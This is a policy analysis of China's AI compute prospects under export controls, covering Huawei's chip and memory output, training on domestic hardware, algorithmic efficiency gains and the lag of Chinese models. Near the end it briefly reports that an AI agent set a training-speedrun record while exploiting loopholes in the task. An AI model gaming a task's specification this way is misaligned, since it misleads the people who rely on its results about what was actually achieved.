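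The controls have also clearly reduced China's production by a lot. Without them, SMIC could have bought EUV machines years ago and Huawei could still order its processors from TSMC. Chinese tools that are already good, such as etchers, have replaced imports much faster than Chinese lithography machines have. If foreign pressure were the main cause of progress, lithography should have advanced faster, since China has faced the strictest limits there.

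The controls probably reduce China's output now and increase its independence later. That is worthwhile for a government that wants a lead during the next few years. A halt lasting decades would leave much more time for the drawback to appear, because if China could build its own DUV machines in quantity, it could keep adding AI chips whatever the controlling states refused to sell it. Relaxing the equipment controls would not avoid that outcome, though, because it would let China expand immediately with better machines.

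## Memory supply and the number of AI chips China can build

Every AI processor needs memory, and China has barely begun to make the right kind, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that SMIC could make processors for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, but they expected Chinese factories to make enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000.

HBM matters because an AI chip spends a lot of its time waiting for data. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory over and over, so memory speed often limits the chip more than arithmetic speed does.

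### Four sources of memory

Huawei relied largely on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025. Samsung alone sent China 11.4 million stacks before the American ban took effect, including 7 million in the month between the ban's announcement and the compliance deadline, according to Patel and colleagues. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

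Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips during the year, with memory from four sources:

| Source of memory | Chip | Number made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-grade Chinese memory | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

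The 950PR and 950DT have the same processor dies, but the 950DT's memory is two and a half times as fast. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts, when a model processes many tokens at once and so does more arithmetic per byte it moves. The 950DT is better for writing answers. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own HBM, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*. Epoch AI doubts this because, in what appears to be a photograph of the chip, the memory is too far from the processor to be HBM. It thinks the memory is more like LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type that China's largest memory maker, CXMT, already produces in quantity.

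The smuggling figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimated it from the monthly revenue of two distributors that had allegedly sent Samsung's HBM to China, counting any unusual increase as sales of smuggled HBM at $15 per gigabyte. It assumed that Huawei got 80% of the memory. Patel and colleagues had reported that the distributors shipped the HBM attached to chips that didn't work. They believed that publicity had ended the practice by September 2025, but that other routes might remain.

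The figure for Chinese HBM now looks optimistic. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, reported that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, was usable in October 2026, compared with about 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix. It also reported that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping HBM from a source it had not named. If some of Huawei's HBM is foreign, Epoch AI has overestimated Chinese production and underestimated smuggling or the stockpile.

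Prices also point to a severe shortage. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000.

### From wafers to H100-equivalents

To estimate what Huawei could make without foreign HBM, Epoch AI starts with the number of wafers CXMT uses for HBM each month. It takes its figures from *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), which puts the number at 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

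CXMT reaches each of these rates only at the end of the year, and Epoch AI allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. These two adjustments cut the estimate for 2026 by a factor of four, from 360,000 wafers to about 90,000. Epoch AI then gives Huawei 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also gives Huawei everything from XMC, a smaller memory maker with a tenth of CXMT's HBM output. The rest of the calculation is:

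chips = Huawei's wafers × usable memory per wafer ÷ memory per chip

H100-equivalents = chips × speed relative to an H100

For 2026, with the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT, this gives:

77,000 wafers × 300 GB ÷ 96 GB ≈ 240,000 chips

240,000 chips × 0.51 ≈ 120,000 H100-equivalents

The same steps give about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. The wafer totals and memory per wafer in this table are back-calculated from Epoch AI's assumptions and results, so they are approximate.

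| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT wafers a month for HBM, at year's end | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| CXMT wafers in time for that year's chips | 90,000 | 730,000 |
| Huawei's wafers, including XMC's | 77,000 | 550,000 |
| Usable memory per wafer | 300 GB | 500 GB |
| Memory per chip | 96 GB | 270 GB |
| Finished chips | 240,000 | 1 million |
| Speed relative to an H100 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Huawei's output with Chinese HBM only (H100-equivalents) | 120,000 | 1 million |
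| Nvidia's output (H100-equivalents) | 23 million | nearly 100 million |

Huawei's total for 2026 is much higher than 120,000 because most of its chips use other memory. Epoch AI estimates that all 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, just under 4% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese production, as Epoch AI assumes elsewhere in its model, the national total is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

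The estimates of Huawei's production, 880,000 in 2026 and 1 million in 2028, aren't directly comparable because the first includes the stockpile, smuggling and lower-grade memory, while the second includes only Chinese HBM. Production with Chinese HBM alone grows about eightfold in those two years. Huawei could also keep making chips with lower-grade memory, although nothing in its published plans suggests this. The 750,000 such chips in the 2026 estimate are equivalent to about 380,000 H100s.

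China's HBM production also depends on what CXMT chooses to make. In 2026 it uses less than a tenth of its wafers for HBM, partly because ordinary memory has been more profitable. Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to raise that share, and their forecast for 2028 implies about 20%. If Beijing ordered CXMT to use half its wafers for HBM, production would be two and a half times the 2028 forecast at the same yields. The government is also pushing CXMT to share its technology with three smaller companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*.

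CXMT would need new equipment to convert that many production lines, particularly for making the vertical connections through each stack. Patel and colleagues thought well-designed sanctions could greatly slow the conversion, but found that CXMT could still buy advanced tools for those connections from Japanese suppliers.

### More smuggling, and the case for 2030

Epoch AI also considers a case where Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. Huawei's AI chip output would then rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls smuggling on this scale implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price.

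SMIC might not have enough manufacturing capacity either. At the yield assumed earlier for the Ascend 950, making a million of those chips takes about 3,300 wafers a month. The 2028 chip uses the same manufacturing process, so its extra speed probably requires more silicon. If so, making 11 million H100-equivalents would take roughly 70,000 wafers a month, close to all the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have in 2027.

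Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 does not depend on smuggling. It assumes that Chinese companies will be starting 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year, well above an outside estimate of 1.4 million, and using 30% of them for HBM. That is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that each new generation of Huawei chip will continue to be twice as fast as the last. Under these assumptions, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

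Epoch AI describes this as a rough calculation, because Huawei hasn't published specifications for the chip. Making the processors would take perhaps 65,000 to 100,000 SMIC wafers a month, even with somewhat denser circuits. That is far below the Chinese targets for 2030 but more than SMIC can make today.

### Why a small share can still be too much

Epoch AI compares these amounts with Nvidia's to judge whether Huawei can catch up, and concludes that it probably can't by 2030. Even 18 million H100-equivalents would be only 18% of what Nvidia may make in 2028, and Nvidia will probably make more by 2030. Supporters of export controls can reasonably cite this as evidence that the controls preserve an American lead.

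A ceiling on China's AI capability depends on how many chips China has, regardless of how many Nvidia makes. If Nvidia halved its production, Huawei's share would roughly double even if China gained no chips. During a halt, Nvidia might stop making AI chips altogether.

Huawei's output is large in absolute terms. The chips it makes in 2026 could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP if they ran for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed. That is three times Greenblatt's guess at the training compute for Claude Mythos Preview. A year's production in the optimistic 2030 case could perform 4 to 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the same time.

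Even the forecast that Huawei will produce only 1% as much as Nvidia is not very reassuring for a long halt. Completing a 10²⁸ FLOP training run in 100 days takes 2.9 million H100-equivalents. At the 2028 rate, Huawei would make that many in three years using only Chinese memory, on top of the roughly 2 million China already had at the end of 2025.

### Why estimates for 2026 differ

Patel and colleagues estimate 250,000 to 300,000 chips and Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million, but they nearly agree on the number with Chinese HBM, which Epoch AI puts at 240,000. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, left out smuggling, and dismissed lower-grade memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei then designed the 950PR around lower-grade memory, and that chip makes up half of Epoch AI's total.

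McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), assumes that Huawei will produce 1 million chips in 2026, or 2 million in a high case. By Epoch AI's measure, these would be worth about 630,000 and 1.3 million H100-equivalents. For 2027, the forecast is 2 million chips, or 4 million in the high case, which would be 1% or 2% of Nvidia's output. McGuire starts from public projections of Huawei's production and assumes that it at least doubles each year. The forecast does not model where the memory comes from, so it includes no sudden shortage when the memory stockpile runs out.

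McGuire's starting point was probably too low. The median case has Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025, and the high case doubles that to show what would happen if most analysts were wrong. Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both put the 2025 total at about 800,000. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000. Officials who relied on that number would have greatly underestimated China's computing power, a serious mistake for anyone trying to enforce a ceiling.

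Two other reports give totals for 2026 that are close to Epoch AI's. The Wall Street Journal, cited by Epoch AI, reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, and EE Times China, cited by TrendForce, gave a figure of 1.6 million. But EE Times China also said Huawei would make 600,000 910Cs, which would need more stockpiled or smuggled HBM than Epoch AI thinks Huawei has.

### Linking thousands of weaker chips

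Two chips with half an H100's speed are usually worse for training than one H100, because more chips have to exchange more data. Counting H100-equivalents doesn't account for this. To compensate, Huawei connects very large groups of chips with fast optical links. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's usual rack. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, it competes directly with Nvidia's system and is more advanced in some respects. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that it also uses nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's system.

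The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due at the end of 2026 and links 8,192 chips. Nvidia's network lets every chip in a rack communicate with any other at full speed, but Huawei can't do this for thousands of chips. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD, and data travelling between groups may have to pass through congested links. The system's performance therefore depends on software that keeps most traffic local. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge this.

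McGuire argues that Huawei won't be able to make many SuperPoDs, and estimates about 600 by 2027 even if production is very high. Nvidia will make almost 300,000 racks over the same period. But each SuperPoD is worth about 4,100 H100-equivalents, so 70 of them running at 40% of their peak speed could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Six hundred would therefore be several times more than a government trying to hold China below that level could allow.

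The chips may also fall short of their rated speed. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, compared with the 76% expected from its specifications. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that only a fraction of Huawei's processor dies and HBM stacks meet their target specifications. Huawei pairs the slower processors with slower memory and sells them as weaker versions of the chip. Epoch AI's conversion uses the standard specifications, so it may overstate what these versions can do.

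### Training on Chinese chips

*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) examined 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. One reason is that Nvidia's CUDA, the software developers use to run work on its chips, has been used and debugged for many more years than Huawei's equivalent, CANN.

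DeepSeek is the best-known example of the difficulty. It reportedly tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia chips.

Meituan reports more success with its run on 50,000 domestic chips. The model, LongCat 2.0, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token:

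6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* concludes that Meituan's account is feasible and consistent. Meituan said its chips had less than 80 gigabytes of memory, which rules out the 910C and points to the older Ascend 910B or something similar. If 50,000 of these ran at 30% of their peak speed, with the normal share of time lost to failures and restarts, the training run would have lasted about 33 days. Nobody outside Meituan has confirmed how smoothly the run went.

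LongCat is behind the leading models. Training it took about a hundredth of the computing power that Greenblatt guessed for Mythos, and outside tests place it near much smaller American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. But the training still used ten times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, and it ran on chips weaker than the ones Huawei makes now.

The same article estimates that training Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that some commentators rank with the leading ones, took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips would need about 49 days for a run that size, with a range of 33 to 146 days. At the speed implied by the 49-day estimate, performing 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would take about a million 950DTs, compared with about 570,000 if they ran at 40% of their peak speed throughout.

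Poor software and unreliable systems would therefore reduce the useful computing power of China's chips by a factor of about two, or perhaps five at the slow end of the range. This matters in 2026, when Huawei will make only about a million 950-series chips, most of them with the slower memory. After 2028, if Epoch AI's forecast is right, a year or two of extra production would make up for a loss of about half. The calculation assumes that Huawei can keep a million chips working together as well as 50,000 do, which nobody has shown.

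Huawei's software is also improving, though analysts disagree about how far it has come. Epoch AI's September 2026 report describes Huawei's CANN as years behind Nvidia's CUDA. A month later, Shan and Patel called Huawei's software and tools already mature and predicted that DeepSeek would mainly use Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek had just released versions of its main programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. This work gives Huawei detailed feedback from one of China's best AI developers, much as Nvidia gets feedback from American ones. The export controls give Huawei and DeepSeek a strong reason to cooperate.

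### Running models on Chinese chips

There is stronger evidence that Huawei's chips can run finished models. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, and said the system was already handling substantial live traffic. Over a two-hour period, the model typically began to answer within 277 milliseconds and then produced about 138 tokens a second for each user, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The prompts were long, averaging about 98,000 tokens, but DeepSeek's servers had already processed and stored 97% of that text.

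凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reported that the chips were 950DTs, the version with HBM. DeepSeek calculated that, at its off-peak prices, each card would bring in about 118 yuan an hour. A card that cost 250,000 yuan would earn that back in about three months of continuous use, before electricity and other costs. Chinese companies can therefore afford to pay several times the normal price for smuggled HBM.

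Running models on Huawei chips frees China's Nvidia chips for training. Huawei's chips also suit reinforcement learning, which is mostly producing text. *The DeepSeek Leak* estimates that Nvidia's GB300 is eight to ten times as fast as Huawei's 950DT in large training runs, but only about three times as fast at producing text. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning, Huawei's chips become a better substitute for Nvidia's, if Huawei can get enough HBM.

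## Getting the same capability from less computing power

China could cross a dangerous threshold without more chips if its researchers learned to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling for years. The cost of training a model to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). That drop came from both cheaper chips and better methods.

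Researchers call the improvement in methods algorithmic progress, although better training data makes up much of it. They usually express it as the factor by which the training compute for a fixed capability falls in a year. The same idea gives a measure called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × gain from better methods since a reference date

After two years of threefold annual gains in efficiency, a data centre that performs 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days can do what would once have taken 9 × 10²⁶. A threshold in FLOP therefore corresponds to a given capability only for the methods in use when it was set. Greenblatt's guess of 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos applies to early 2026, and a developer who reproduced the model in 2028 would probably need much less.

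### Estimates from 1.6 to 60 times a year

The most commonly cited estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance falls threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found a halving time of about eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, citing a 2024 study. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reports a much wider range for Ho and colleagues' estimate, 1.5 to 64 times a year, calculated with updated data.

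Other researchers find the model that reached a given score with the least training compute at each date, then draw a line through the results. Few developers publish their training compute, so a few models can determine the whole line. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses this method but averages over many capability levels.

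A third approach is to train old and new designs side by side. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes such an experiment with the model designs and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment for 2012 to 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead starts from the falling price of running open-weight models and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the range for that estimate.

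| Source | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small experiments | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to larger runs | 2.1 | |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model of past language models | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of running open models | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess from the literature, for all kinds of training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
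| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability level | 60 | |

The lowest estimates leave a lot out. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, and did not cover reinforcement learning or artificial training data. The narrow range of its estimate reflects only the noise in that experiment. The highest estimates may count some copying as progress. A small model that learns from a large one looks very efficient because its total leaves out the computing power used to train the large one. However, Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude such models and still found very fast progress.

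Threefold a year is therefore a reasonable middle figure for the basic training of language models, though it may be too low if we count everything developers now do. MIRI's measure is the noisiest, but it is closest to what a ceiling has to guard against because it tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach a given capability.

### How a fixed requirement shrinks

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods.

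| Years from now | FLOP needed at 1.5 times a year | FLOP needed at 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁸ | 10²⁸ |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²³ |

Huawei's Horinger site, at its August 2026 size and 40% of peak speed, could perform 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. With no new chips, it could complete the dangerous run after about nine years of efficiency improvements at the slower rate, or a little over three at the faster one. After ten years at the faster rate, about 50 H100s would be enough for the run. Inspectors would struggle to find so few chips, and smugglers could bring them in a few crates.

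Nobody knows whether threefold progress could last ten years. If it did, governments would have to keep lowering any limit they had set on compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that such limits would probably become unworkable at some point, for example if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Leaders first, laggards later

Better methods help everyone, so they don't necessarily help China catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain this with a simple model in which hardware prices determine how many computing operations a budget buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. When hardware prices fall or algorithms improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper (the "access effect") and a given budget buys more performance (the "performance effect").

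If three developers have large, medium and small budgets, and none can yet afford a certain capability, improving efficiency brings it within reach of the largest spender first, then the medium one, and eventually the smallest. By then the largest has moved on to capabilities the others lack. The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone learns of each improvement. When Pilz and colleagues relax these assumptions, the leaders do even better, because they raise their spending faster and keep some discoveries secret.

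The leader's advantage shrinks in one case, when further improvement is worth little. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that everyone else could catch up. Pilz and colleagues had technical and practical limits like this in mind, but a legal halt would have the same effect. The controlling states would stop advancing while the computing power needed to match them kept falling.

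A halt would also weaken a defence they recommend. In their model, the leader can use its stronger systems to find and fix weaknesses before rivals with weaker systems exploit them. If the leader halts, its rivals' systems eventually catch up.

### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find out where these gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same result. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

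The team then compared the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it displaced. In small runs the transformer was about 8 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times at a higher one, and its advantage kept growing with compute. Extrapolating to about 10²² FLOP, typical of a notable model in 2023, the team estimated that switching to the transformer multiplied efficiency by 352. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in large runs, multiplied it by another 3.7. Together these two changes explain most of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could account for. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period might have been only twentyfold.

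If this pattern holds, a country short of chips will gain less from each future discovery. The researchers conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. They also warn against projecting past rates forward. Compared with an LSTM, a modern type of transformer seems to improve by 63% a year as developers make it larger, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold.

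This result favors a ceiling, but the evidence for it is thin. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result for 2023 depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues had looked in their own data for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible. DeepSeek-V3 also took over 200 times as much compute as the 2023 model in the extrapolation, so Chinese developers already train at a large enough scale to get the full benefit of the transformer.

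Three members of the same group had argued a few months earlier that limited budgets would matter less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from the standard relation between compute and a language model's prediction error:

error = A × C^(−0.155) + a floor that no model can get below

More compute lowers a model's error towards a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and halving the part of the error above that floor takes about 90 times as much compute. "Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" compares a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on every model. Both benefit from the same better chips and algorithms. On these figures, the leader's advantage grows for about three years and then shrinks towards nothing, because both are approaching the same floor. The paper concludes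 that restricting total compute may not be enough to stop frontier abilities from becoming ubiquitous.

A small difference in prediction error can still mean a large difference in what a model can do. A follow-up from the group, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), showed that whether gaps close depends on the measure. They close on any measure with a maximum, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly, but can last forever on one without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete. For example, a cheap phone can now beat any human at chess, but it will never reliably beat the best chess computer.

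For many dangerous abilities, most of the harm becomes possible once a model passes a fixed level. Fogelson and colleagues call compute controls "a delay rather than a permanent ceiling" for these abilities. They assume that China's effective compute will keep growing exponentially, even if more slowly than America's. Efficiency gains that depend on scale would usefully lengthen the delay but not make it permanent.

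### What DeepSeek saved

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that came to $5.576 million, and many people took this for the whole cost of building a leading model.

Part of the saving was real. DeepSeek's V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and much of its training was done in fast 8-bit arithmetic. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a roughly comparable model released five months earlier, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than eleven times as much. Meta chose a simpler design that uses every parameter for every token, so the comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency gain.

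DeepSeek said the $5.576 million left out earlier research and test runs. The figure also left out salaries, data and the price of buying the chips. If V3's final run was the same share of research computing as Denain and Wu found at other AI companies, the computing alone would have cost about $25 million to $58 million. V3 is good evidence that a Chinese company can match a foreign model with a tenth of the compute, but because DeepSeek trained it on American chips, it is little evidence of how the company would do without foreign chips.

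DeepSeek's more recent work continues the trend. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the basic version of the company's September 2026 model is about as good at knowledge, reasoning and coding as the larger V4-Pro, with a third of the parameters and a quarter as many active for each token. DeepSeek trained the model on 45 trillion tokens, with 16 billion parameters active for each. At six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about 30% more than V3 took, for a far more capable model.

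The true total is higher because this sum leaves out reinforcement learning and the training of the teacher models used in a final stage of distillation. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on most benchmarks, but admits that it trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. Some dangerous abilities may also need that knowledge.

DeepSeek has also saved a lot of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the scarcest part of a Chinese AI chip. A running model uses HBM to store data about the text it has already processed, called the KV cache. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the V4 models' cache for a million tokens is about 2% the size of a common design's. V4.1-Flash needs about a quarter as much cache as V4-Flash, or less than a gigabyte per million tokens. The chips still have to hold the model itself, but a smaller cache lets the same amount of HBM serve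 more users or produce more of the attempts that reinforcement learning depends on.

### Whether better methods need more chips

Some people worry that a shortage of compute will drive Chinese companies to find better algorithms. Anthropic's paper *2028* argues that algorithmic improvements multiply the effect of compute but can't replace it, and that finding them takes a lot of compute.

If a new method makes everyone's chips three times as useful, a country with ten times as many chips as China still has ten times the effective compute. But China's effective compute has also tripled, so preserving that lead does not help keep China below a dangerous level of capability.

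Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small tests but fail in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the opposite can also happen, so researchers who can't do large runs may discard a method that would have worked at scale. Companies therefore need large tests to find out which ideas work, and Chinese companies can run fewer of them than American ones.

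They can still do quite a few trial runs, though. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, takes about 2,900 H100-equivalents for 100 days. On paper, China's stock at the end of 2025 was enough for almost 700 of these runs at once. The shortage would be most serious for ideas whose benefits only show up above 10²⁶ FLOP.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports Anthropic's view of the frontier. It attributes most progress there to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. But it finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, where a country under a ceiling would be. It also finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same capability, so an inefficient developer could gain a great deal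 by learning what a better one knows. The study adds that part of this knowledge is proprietary and may spread slowly.

### Research during a halt

Chinese companies now learn from American papers, from researchers who change jobs and from seeing which new products work. A halt would reduce this learning, especially if the states imposing the controls also banned the research, as MIRI proposes. Once China had caught up with what others had already found, its own researchers would have to make more of the discoveries.

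How much Chinese developers would slow down without foreign methods depends on how much of their progress is borrowed, which nobody has measured. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability threefold each year, and half of that progress, on a logarithmic scale, comes from abroad. On its own, China would cut the requirement by a factor of the square root of three, or about 1.7, each year, so a tenfold cut would take 4.2 years rather than 2.1. DeepSeek's record suggests that China's own contribution is already substantial.

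*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the gains Gundlach and colleagues found may favour large training runs because developers were planning large runs. If a lasting embargo ruled those out, Chinese researchers would have good reason to look instead for methods that work well in small ones.

AI could replace some of the lost help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. The same article reports that Anthropic says its Claude models can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach.

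Efficiency research suits AI particularly well because it is easy to check whether a new method reaches the same score with less compute. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which AI agents tried to shorten the training of a small image classifier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record, though it also exploited loopholes in the task. Selecting training data, which produced most of the gains in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, also suits AI because, as Greenblatt has pointed out, automated researchers could try different selections and measure the results.

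Research without such a clear test of success is harder. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most evaluations of AI agents as researchers cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results. It concludes from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended research. Models are improving quickly, so that conclusion could be out of date within months.

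The extreme possibility is that AI takes over the research completely and each improvement speeds up the next. Epoch AI explains that this acceleration would continue only if the returns to research are above one, meaning that doubling all the research ever done more than doubles efficiency. Each improvement would then let the same chips do enough extra research to find the next one faster. If the returns are below one, the acceleration would fade. Published estimates include values both above and below one.

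In Epoch AI's article, Anson Ho is inclined to doubt that there would be a runaway process, because testing new methods would still take compute. But he puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a single year at about 15% once AI has automated the research. A gain that large would cut a requirement of 10²⁹ FLOP to 10²⁴, which China could meet thousands of times over. An embargo, which Ho was not writing about, would leave China fewer chips for running automated researchers and testing their ideas, so its chance of such a gain is probably lower.

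A capability ceiling just below AI that can do research unaided would still let China build AI that needs only a little supervision. Those systems could then help find ways to reduce the computing power needed for AI that does unaided research, until China could build it with the chips it already has.

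## How far Chinese models trail and how much they copy

Every model to lead Epoch AI's Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. That is a short delay for a country with a fraction of America's chips, and it may be partly because Chinese companies copy American models. Copying matters for a halt because Chinese companies can't copy models that American companies haven't built.

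### Turning test scores into months

The index combines a model's results on many tests into one number. The lag is the time since an American model first scored as high. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scores 144.6, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, so it was eight months behind. The best American score at the time was 154.0, 9.4 points higher, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that speed, a rise of 9.4 points also takes eight months. DeepSeek's score is uncertain by about three points either way, so the lag could be two to three months longer or shorter.

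The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and borrows a method from school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task from the pattern of successes:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. It gave V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

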